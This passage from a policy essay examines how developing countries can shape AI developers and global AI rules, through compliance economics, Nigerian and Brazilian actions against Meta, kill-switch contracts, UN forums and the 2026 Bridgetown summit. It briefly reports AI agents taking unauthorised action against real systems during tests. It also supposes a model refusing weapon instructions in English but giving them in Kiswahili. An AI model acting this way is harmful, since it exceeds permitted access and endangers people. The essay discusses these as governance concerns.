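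| Brazil | Over 200 million people, middle income | A data protection authority that has made Meta suspend AI training | Binding rules on courts, elections and some crimes; general AI bill pending |
| Nigeria | Over 200 million people, low average income | Regulators that have fined Meta, with mixed results | One bill, not passed |
| Barbados | Fewer than 300,000 people, high income | A small data protection office | Not studied |

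Consumers in all four countries rarely move abroad, and the cost to a developer of making a different version of its product for one country depends on the rule. India comes closest to having a large enough market, but it has chosen mostly voluntary rules. Brazil has more binding law but a smaller market. Barbados's market is too small, however good its laws are.

Bradford also tied regulatory capacity to income per person. In 2021 she thought Chinese consumers were not yet rich enough to care as much as Europeans do about strict protection. Average income in India is about a fifth of China's, so on this view it would be a long time before Indian consumers cared as much. But Schwab and colleagues found that Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria had drafted the most demanding AI bills outside the EU, while richer Japan and Singapore preferred voluntary rules. None of the four bills had passed by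 July 2026, so they are better evidence of political will than of capacity.

### Would the developer stay?

A developer that cares only about money will obey a costly rule if it earns more by staying than the rule costs:

Gain from staying = countries with the rule × margin per country − cost of compliance

A developer's margin in a country is what it earns there after paying to serve its customers. Suppose the margin is $2 million in each country, and a rule requires $10 million of extra testing and retraining. If only one country adopts the rule, the developer would lose $8 million by staying, so it leaves. If six adopt the same rule, the developer does the work once, earns a combined margin of $12 million and gains $2 million by staying.

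The six countries have to keep their rules the same. If each also required its own paperwork, costing the developer $500,000 per country, the developer would lose $1 million by staying. All six also have to keep the rule. If one dropped it, the developer could sell there without complying, and would earn $2 million in total whether it complied in the other five or left them. The developer could persuade a country to drop the rule by offering it free computing credits.

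If the $10 million is a one-off cost and the developer earns the margin every year, the margin from even a single country covers the cost after five years. But developers replace their models often, and if a rule applies to each new model, they have to pay much of the cost again.

A developer may also refuse to comply with a rule it can afford because it fears that larger markets will copy the rule. If it sees a 10 per cent chance of this happening, and complying in those markets would cost $50 million, it should add $5 million to the cost of complying. It would then lose $3 million by staying in the six countries. But leaving gives those customers to a competitor and makes customers elsewhere wonder whether they can rely on the company.

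A government also has to weigh the risk that a rule will make the developer leave, because people would then lose a useful service. Suppose a product brings a country $20 million of benefits a year and causes $5 million of harm, for a net value of $15 million. A rule that prevented all the harm would raise the net value to $20 million if the developer stayed, but reduce it to zero if the developer left. The rule is therefore worth the risk only if the chance of the developer leaving is below 25 per cent. If people could switch to a substitute worth $12 million a year, the government could accept a chance of up to 62 per cent. Having a tested open-weight model as a fallback therefore gives a government more leverage, even if the model is never used.

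Companies that threaten to leave a country do not always mean it. After Nigeria's competition tribunal upheld a $220 million fine on Meta, WhatsApp threatened to leave the country. *Meta $220M Fine in Nigeria* (Riliwan, 2025) reports that the regulator dismissed the threat as a pressure tactic. More than a year later, Meta was still negotiating with the regulator.

### What twenty jurisdictions have put in their rules

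Countries can combine their markets only if their rules match, and so far few rules do. Schwab and colleagues studied the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer but matter as markets, regional rule-makers or negotiators. The 20 include six developing countries: Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa. The team chose the jurisdictions partly for regional spread and partly for the languages it could read, not at random, so the results may not hold for other countries.

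In June and July 2026 the researchers searched official gazettes, legal databases and regulators' websites, and found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that addressed general-purpose AI or its particular risks. They sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing, prohibitions and their monitoring, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision they recorded who had the duty, whether it was legally binding and the consequences of ignoring it. They also recorded when a complete search found nothing. An AI model proposed many of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

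Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, were in binding law. The EU had 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions had none. South Africa had no provisions of any kind, because its government had withdrawn a draft AI policy in April.

Very few of the rules apply to the company that builds the model. Of 136 provisions on testing, six were binding. The paper's detailed findings count two that require developers to test their models, one in the EU and one in South Korea, but its summary lists the EU as the only place with such a duty. Outside the EU, no binding rule in force required developers to report serious incidents.

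Most of the 127 prohibitions applied too late to affect how developers build models. Ninety banned a use of AI, and a regulator can act on a banned use only after somebody has broken the rule. Another 24 banned a capability, which a regulator can test for before release. More than half of the prohibitions did not specify any way to detect a breach.

Even the two strictest systems cover different models. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also meet two other conditions. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore have extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea. Six small countries that copied from both systems could not assume that one round of compliance work would satisfy them all.

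The study covers written rules, which can differ from practice. For example, a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies treat a ministry's guidance as an order. The four areas also come partly from EU law, which makes the EU look more complete. Still, the findings fit the view of Anton Leicht, a critic the paper discusses, that countries without frontier developers can achieve more by governing how people use AI. Most of the twenty already do this.

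### Contracts and the right to switch off

At the Bridgetown summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a developer's models in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of the sale, according to allAfrica.

A ministry can make sure it is able to cut off an AI model in its own services by sending every question through a server it controls, where an official can block the supplier within seconds. The contract then has to let the ministry stop paying and require the supplier to return the ministry's data, delete its own copies and help with the move to another model. Without these terms, the ministry could switch the model off but might have to turn it back on.

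Such a contract would not stop people from using a free chatbot on their phones. The government would need a law and the help of internet companies to block one, and the Grok blocks show how easily users can get round such measures. The contract also would not stop an AI agent that attacked from abroad. Britain's government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). Mottley's version of the kill switch is easier to defend as a buyer's right to stop using what it bought.

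Governments have more experience with ordinary purchase conditions. Under Japan's 2026 guideline, suppliers of generative AI must complete check sheets on testing, and officials check the system before release and again after a major update. These terms bind only companies that sell to the government, but they apply equally to foreign and domestic suppliers, which makes them easier to defend against accusations of protectionism.

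Regulators can also influence foreign developers through their local customers. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects banks to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Schwab and colleagues class this as guidance, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. A central bank in a poorer country could do the same without a new AI law. A foreign developer would then have to satisfy the reviewers or lose the banks' business, but it could satisfy them without changing its model.

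### Making developers pay for harm

Mottley also agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in Barbados. The example is realistic because, according to Schwab and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers disclosed in July 2026 that agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems during tests.

The bank would have to trace the attack to the developer, persuade a court that it could hear the case, and collect damages from a company that might have no assets in Barbados. The government could make collection easier by requiring AI suppliers to hold insurance that pays claims in Barbados. This requirement would not help if the agent belonged to a company that sold nothing there.

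Two Nigerian rulings reported in September 2026 show how much lawsuits against foreign technology companies depend on evidence. In Lagos, a judge held that Meta could not rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for profiling them for advertising, and ordered it to pay $100,000 and comply within eight weeks (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*). In Delta State, another judge dismissed a woman's $25 million privacy claim against Meta because she had not provided enough evidence (Agbo, 2026, *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Delta*). An award of $100,000 is trivial for Meta, but a thousand like it would cost $100 million. Neither case concerned damage by an AI agent, which would be harder to prove.

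### Nigeria's fines on Meta

In February 2025 the Nigeria Data Protection Commission fined Meta $32.8 million after a 17-month investigation that covered more than 60 million people. It also ordered Meta to get explicit consent for targeted advertising, to stop sending Nigerians' data abroad without approval, and to assess how its algorithms affected human rights. The fine came to about 55 cents per person, so the orders could have mattered more than the fine.

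Meta went to court and threatened to shut down its Nigerian operations. The two sides settled in October 2025, and the newspaper Premium Times later obtained the agreement. According to its report, *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (allAfrica, 2026), the commission gave up the fine and its specific orders. Meta promised its "best endeavours" to improve data protection, admitted no wrongdoing and paid the commission's legal fees.

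The commission disputes part of this. According to TheNigeriaLawyer, the commission says that it reduced the fine, that Meta paid some of it, and that the rest became joint work such as awareness campaigns and translations of the data protection law. It has not disclosed how much Meta paid. In both accounts, vaguer promises replaced many of the orders.

Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, told Premium Times that there was no strong evidence that Meta had changed how it treats Nigerians' data. He said the company's privacy features in Nigeria are part of a global system shaped by stricter rules in places such as Europe. If he is right, the Brussels effect has done more to protect Nigerians than their own regulator's case has.

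The competition case has gone better for the regulator. In April 2025 the FCCPC (2025), Nigeria's competition and consumer protection commission, announced that a tribunal had upheld its actions on nearly every disputed point. ARTICLE 19 (2024), which campaigns for free expression, had noted that Meta might treat the $220 million fine as a "cost of doing business", and attached more importance to the commission's orders, including one requiring a screen where WhatsApp users could refuse to share extra data. By September 2026 Meta was seeking a settlement, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026). The regulator should accept a smaller fine before it agrees to drop the screen, because anyone with a phone can check whether the screen exists.

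In June 2026 a court struck down a third penalty, a 60 billion naira sanction that Nigeria's advertising regulator had imposed on Facebook's Nigerian company. The judge ruled that the regulator had exceeded its powers and denied the company a fair hearing, according to Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON's N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria*.

### Payment for training data

Developing countries bring two valuable assets to AI, data and large young populations, according to *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026), a paper for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries. The paper also warns that these countries could remain suppliers of data and cheap labour while the profits go elsewhere. A country can use either asset as leverage only if it can withhold it.

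Data is hard to withhold once a company has copied it. In India, the news agency ANI sued OpenAI in November 2024 for training on its articles without permission. OpenAI disputed the court's jurisdiction and said it had already excluded ANI's website from future training. The case therefore affected training data, but only for one publisher among millions of sources.

In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a broader solution. Developers could train on any lawfully obtained work, and creators could not refuse, but developers would have to pay royalties to a central body that would distribute them to creators. This would spare small publishers the cost of a lawsuit, but it would affect who profits from a model more than how the model behaves.

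Brazil's pending AI bill would make developers pay for copyrighted works, but the country has already had faster results with its data protection law. In July 2024, its data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' public posts to train AI. Meta responded by switching off its generative AI tools in Brazil, a much smaller loss than leaving the country. The authority lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform users and give them a simpler way to object. Brazilians gained more control over future training, but Meta could still train on the posts of everyone who did not object.

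### Workers, minerals and data-centre sites

Former content moderator Daniel Motaung sued Meta and its contractor Sama in Kenya in 2022 over pay and working conditions. More than 180 other moderators brought a second case the next year. Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear claims against a foreign company, but the Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024. The ruling matters for AI because AI developers use similar contractors to label training data.

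However, companies can move the work to another country. Sama stopped moderating content for Meta in 2023, and by 2025 another contractor was doing such work in Ghana, where moderators were preparing their own lawsuits. This illustrates Bradford's condition about mobility, since a company can hire Ghanaian workers instead of Kenyan ones but can't replace its Kenyan consumers in the same way. A common standard for pay and psychological care across several countries would give companies less reason to move.

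Mineral deposits can't be moved, but the country that mines them is often several steps away from AI developers in the supply chain. In 2025 the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which produces most of the world's cobalt, suspended exports and then replaced the ban with quotas. The price more than doubled during the year. Most cobalt goes into batteries and metal alloys, so this affected carmakers long before any AI company. A government that wanted to influence AI would do better to ask chip and server makers for local investment or training than to demand safer models from AI developers, which don't buy its ore.

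A government has the most influence over a data centre before construction starts, when it can still refuse land, water or a power connection. A Chilean court used this kind of power in the case that led Google to change its cooling plans. Before construction, though, the company can also still choose another country. Once it has built, it can't easily leave, but the permits usually limit what the government can ask for. A government could also ask for cheap computing time for its universities or a contribution to the power grid. These terms are valuable locally, but a developer can meet them without changing its models.

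### How a small country could reach the model

None of these cases shows a developing country changing how a developer trains a frontier model to be safe. The Grok blocks came closest to changing a product worldwide, but Britain was also applying pressure. Brazil's order and ANI's lawsuit affected small parts of the training data. Fines, purchase rules and building permits have mostly changed local terms. Mottley's cut-off right and her idea of making developers pay for rogue agents are too new to have a track record.

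A small country may have a better chance of influencing a developer if it takes its evidence to a regulator with more power over that developer. The EU's AI Office can demand information from developers, run its own evaluations and require developers to change a model or withdraw it from the market. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions in the study have a body for evaluating AI, but only the EU's has the power to act on its findings. Schwab and colleagues suggest that other countries could keep databases of serious incidents and share them with the office.

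Suppose Kenyan evaluators find that a model refuses to give instructions for a weapon in English but gives them in Kiswahili. Someone in Brussels could also ask in Kiswahili, so the EU's AI Office would have its own reason to act. If the developer corrected the model, Kenyans would benefit without their government having to threaten the company. The office would have less reason to pursue a chatbot that sends women to a closed clinic in Kisumu, because that fault doesn't put Europeans at risk. The office also has few staff for its duties, and the better-resourced partner in this kind of collaboration tends to set the agenda.

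## How far do developing countries shape international AI rules?

Developing countries have growing influence on what governments write about AI but very little on what frontier developers do. They hold most of the votes in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly has created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but neither can make a developer change a model.

A Kenyan delegate might attend a meeting and describe chatbots that fail in Kiswahili. If others agree, the final text may include a sentence on testing in local languages. This helps a patient who uses one of these chatbots only if a developer then tests its model in Kiswahili and fixes the problems it finds. Most figures on participation count attendance, which is the easiest of these steps.

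### What each route can bind

| Route | Who can take part | What it can bind |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All 193 members, one vote each | The UN's own budget and staff; for everything else it can only recommend |
| UN Security Council | 15 members, five with a veto | All UN members |
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts | Nobody |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and civil society | Nobody |
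| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | Nobody, unless a government turns a pledge into law |
| Treaties | Countries that join | Countries that ratify |
| Standards bodies | National standards organisations and their experts | Nobody, until a law, contract or trade rule adopts the standard |

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote. The United States led one, on safe and trustworthy systems, and China led the other, on capacity-building. Many countries supported both, which was easy to do because neither resolution created a legal duty. The Security Council could create one, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

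The Scientific Panel supplies evidence, and Guterres described it as the first global, fully independent scientific body on AI, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). No more than two members can share a nationality, so American and Chinese experts cannot dominate it. Its co-chairs are Bengio, from Canada, and Ressa, from the Philippines. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Although the majority could create the panel over American objections, it cannot make American companies answer the panel's questions.

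The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every government a place to speak. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia as the co-chairs. Co-chairs have some influence on the text because they summarise what governments said, but no government has to act on their summary.

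Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru helped negotiate the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, although none of them is a member of the Council. The convention is firmest on governments' own use of AI and gives each country more freedom in how it deals with private companies. Even a country that helped write the convention would need a domestic regulator to enforce rules on AI developers.

### Who attends and who writes

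In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven major AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles, a G7 statement and declarations from the first AI safety summits. It found that 118 countries, or 61 per cent of UN members, had joined none of them, while seven rich countries had joined them all.

The count shows that few countries took part in these forums, but some forums were restricted by design, since a country can't just decide to join the G7. The count also doesn't distinguish between countries that shaped an agreement and those that only signed it. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda count as participants because they endorsed the declaration from Britain's 2023 summit, whether or not their delegates influenced the text.

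According to allAfrica, Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the July dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. He probably meant international meetings devoted to AI, because every UN member could take part in the debates on the 2024 resolutions. The figures of 111 and 118 are based on different definitions, so subtracting one from the other would not show how many countries are still left out.

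At the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Negotiating the wording of a text can take officials months, however, and a small country's UN mission may have one diplomat covering AI, climate finance and several other subjects, who can't attend several negotiations at once.

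### Technical standards

Work on technical standards gets less publicity than a summit but sometimes gives countries more influence. Two international bodies, ISO and the IEC, run a joint committee on AI. Experts sent by national standards organisations draft a text over several years, and the organisations that participate in the committee then vote on it. A draft generally needs two thirds of those votes, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it.

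If 30 organisations vote, eight can block a draft. Eight developing countries voting together could therefore stop a bad standard, but they would need experts in the drafting group to get a good one. Suppose an engineer earning $32,000 a year spends half the year on this work and makes three trips at $4,000 each. That would cost $28,000 a year, or less than $5,000 for each of six countries sharing the engineer.

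Voluntary international standards can limit how a government regulates. World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base their technical regulations for products on international standards where suitable ones exist. A health regulator that wanted stricter requirements than the international standard for an AI diagnostic device might have to justify them to its trading partners. It is less clear how far these rules apply to a chatbot supplied over the internet.

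Standards can also affect developers directly, because customers ask for them in contracts, but their usefulness depends on what they require. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, so a company could meet it and still sell a model that gives poor advice in Hausa. A standard requiring developers to report results separately for each language they advertise would be more useful to a health ministry, and someone from a country where people speak those languages is most likely to propose it.

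### What a voting majority could win on money

Money for AI capacity has been one of developing countries' most consistent demands. In September 2024 they got it included in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. Under the compact, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had to consider a UN advisory body's proposal for a global fund. By November 2026, developing countries had obtained a report and a fundraising target, but no fund.

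The General Assembly's one way to make members pay is through the UN's regular budget, since it sets both the total and each member's share. A budget decision needs two thirds of the members voting, or 129 if all 193 vote. The Group of 77, the main alliance of developing countries, has more than 130 members. In theory, its members could add the $1 billion version of the fund to the budget without any rich country's support.

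In practice this plan would probably fail. The regular budget for 2026 is about $3.45 billion, so the fund would increase it by 29 per cent. The United States, whose share is 22 per cent, would owe another $220 million and already has large arrears. China often sides with the group, but its share is about 20 per cent, so it would owe another $200 million and might not vote for the plan either. Members have usually agreed the budget by consensus since the 1980s, because a majority gains little by passing a budget that the largest contributors refuse to fund.

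### The New Delhi summit

The series of AI summits that began in Britain first came to a developing country in February 2026, when India hosted the AI Impact Summit. The British summit had concentrated on catastrophic risks, while India's gave more attention to who would use AI and benefit from it. Guterres told the meeting that a few wealthy countries or billionaires could not decide AI's future alone, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026).

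The Star's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026) reported that the American delegation warned against centralised control of AI while Guterres promoted the UN panel as the basis for "science-led governance". More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, still endorsed the summit's closing declaration. Its commitments, including a charter on spreading access to AI, were voluntary, which is probably why both powers could accept it.

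India's success in changing the subject owed a lot to its size, because the chief executives of AI developers have good commercial reasons to visit such a large market. A smaller host needs another way to attract them, and Barbados found one by holding its summit with the UN.

### The Bridgetown summit

The government of Barbados and the UN held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. The UN had expected about 150 participants, in person or online, but *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026) reports that more than 250 took part, from governments, technology companies, AI safety bodies, universities and civil society. Before the meeting, the UN said that ministers from Norway and Finland and a senior US diplomat would attend, and that Chinese experts were expected.

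The organisers left out military uses of AI. Alongside safety, they scheduled a roundtable on access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. Prime Minister Mia Mottley argued that these subjects belong together, because a country that can't understand and regulate AI systems can't protect its people.

The Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua. Participants also proposed regional GPU pools and stronger institutions for managing AI risks. Because governments did not negotiate the call line by line, participants could finish it in a day, and no single country could strike out a sentence it disliked. For the same reason, the call commits no government to anything.

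Guterres added a more ambitious request. He asked UN members to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight", as Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reported. The framework would include:

- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- safeguards and standards
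- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support for countries to put all this into practice

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, described the framework more modestly. He told reporters before the summit that it was neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety infrastructure. Such a framework could help a ministry write a test plan, but it could not give anyone independent oversight of a frontier model, because evaluators would still need access that only the developer or its home government can grant. Members will have to decide which version of the framework they want. Guterres said he would advise his successor to take up the subject.

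Countries can start local testing without waiting. Guterres called for comparable evaluations, common terms and more capacity to check AI systems in local conditions, and accepted that no single model suits every country. If Kenya and Tanzania each tested a maternal health chatbot and used the same method to record the emergencies it missed, they could learn from each other's results.

Sharing reports of serious incidents and near misses would need more preparation. Amandeep Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 cyber incident response teams and low-income countries have six. There are 25 low-income countries, so at least 19 have no team of their own to receive and act on a warning.

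### The Nordic appeal and the Paris Call

Two earlier appeals contributed to the summit. In September the leaders of Norway and Finland issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls for mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators, and for governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

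An institution with those powers would do much more than the framework Amandeep Gill described. Governments have so far agreed only to call for someone to explore it.

The first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, but nobody from Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia. By 20 November the number of countries had risen to 32. The text makes two points that matter to poorer countries, but provides no money for either. It says that oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, and that countries in all regions should have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

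President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November. Six high-income countries signed that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All but France had already signed the Nordic appeal. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers were not among them.

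Companies signed the Paris Call, so it involves developers more directly than a UN resolution does. Signatories agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and to create a public repository for tests and results. They also promised to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, so a country can use this promise only if it has such an authority.

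The French AI safety group CeSIA said that Macron's Paris Call lacks enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). For example, the companies promised shutdown mechanisms, but the call gives no outsider the power to punish a company that fails to provide one. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron suggested remedying this by requiring companies to accept the call's principles as a condition of access to markets. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had now signed.

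If a market the size of the European Union adopted it, the promises would be much harder to ignore. But a Ghanaian start-up hoping to sell in Europe might then have to meet requirements designed for OpenAI.

Finland's communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said the Bridgetown summit had heeded the Nordic appeal, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Mottley reported that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, which closely matches the Nordic appeal. Barbados and the UN thus gave the Nordic governments a more representative audience. In return, the agenda included language testing and computing power as well as frontier risks.

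### Safety or development first

Guterres told the summit that AI models should not advance faster than people's capacity to keep them safe. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, agreed that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but said it needed to spread faster in the Global South. Microsoft would earn money from that spread, which many governments in the Global South also want.

Building AI capacity and regulating AI conflict less than the speeches suggest. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for slower AI development, while those of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press on. A slowdown in frontier development would do little immediate harm to a ministry that is still connecting an existing model to its treatment guidelines, and it would give the regulator more time to test that model before the next version arrives. But the ministry would lose later improvements,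 which might include better answers in small languages.

The conflict is sharper over diplomats' time and donors' money. A government with one AI negotiator has to choose between a meeting on verifying frontier models and one on financing data collection. It can sometimes pursue both goals by offering to sign frontier safety commitments in exchange for something specific, such as funded places for its evaluators in joint tests. Kenya and South Africa supported the Nordic appeal and got a general sentence about access, which was worth less than a named sum or a set number of places would have been.

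### Universal or small forums

Small forums can agree on more precise rules than large ones. Suppose a clause needs every government's consent, and each government independently has a 99 per cent chance of accepting it. The chance that all accept is about 90 per cent with ten governments and 14 per cent with all 193 UN members. If each government's chance is 95 per cent, those figures fall to 60 per cent and almost zero. Diplomats respond by making the clause vaguer until nobody objects.

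Governments don't decide independently, and a UN majority can outvote a few opponents. But a rule on frontier models would be much less useful if the United States or China rejected it. If only the other 191 UN members adopted it, the rule would directly cover only about a tenth of the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers.

The main argument for the UN is legitimacy. A small group can write a strong rule that ignores everyone outside it, as the first list of Paris signatories suggests. Guterres acknowledges that institutions such as the UN still reflect the world of 1945, but argues that only the UN represents everyone.

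Dividing the work between small groups and the UN dialogue would suit developing countries better than choosing one of them. The small groups could write testing methods and incident forms, and participants in the UN dialogue could review these each year and identify where they don't fit poorer countries. For this to work, the small groups would have to bring drafts to the dialogue while they can still change them.

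### American and Chinese offers

The United States offers developing countries its companies' products and opposes giving the UN authority over AI. In September, President Donald Trump hosted American technology executives who agreed to a voluntary safety code, according to the Grenada Chronicle. A foreign government that buys these companies' models may benefit from the code but has no formal way to enforce it.

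China presents itself as a partner in capacity-building and supports a larger role for the UN. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. The organization could bind only the states that join, and only as far as its founding agreement allows. Before joining, a government should check whether the agreement gives members equal votes, who pays, and whether members can leave without losing access to shared systems.

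The organisation could not oversee OpenAI or Anthropic unless the United States joined. It might be more useful in dealing with Chinese developers, which make many of the leading open-weight models. For instance, members could ask these developers to publish test results in the members' languages and see whether they comply.

Developing countries can accept parts of both the American and Chinese offers, as their support for both 2024 resolutions suggests. This is harder with hardware, because American export rules can restrict how a data centre serves Chinese customers. Training courses, datasets and test methods come with fewer such conditions, so a government can take them from either country more safely.

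### Coalitions on single demands

Developing countries are unlikely to negotiate as one bloc. India trains its own models and has joined the American-led Pax Silica. Kenya belongs to the international network of testing bodies and signed the Nordic appeal. Barbados has no prospect of an AI industry on India's scale and mainly needs affordable protection from other countries' systems. A rule that made developers pay for local testing would help Barbados, which buys AI systems, but could burden Indian companies that sell them.

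Okolo and Raji's remedies for this imbalance include shifting resources to these countries and giving them a meaningful part in decisions. More seats alone would not give them that part, because delegates need funding for technical advisers as well as travel if they are to propose amendments and defend them. Governments that share a language or a region could also divide the meetings between them and exchange notes, as governments sharing a standards engineer would.

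Smaller coalitions can form around one demand at a time. They could start with the Paris Call's planned repository, because the companies have already agreed to publish some of their findings. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could offer a set of Kiswahili health questions and ask each company to publish its model's results. They would not need a UN vote, and any company that declined would have to explain why its promise to publish did not cover Kiswahili.
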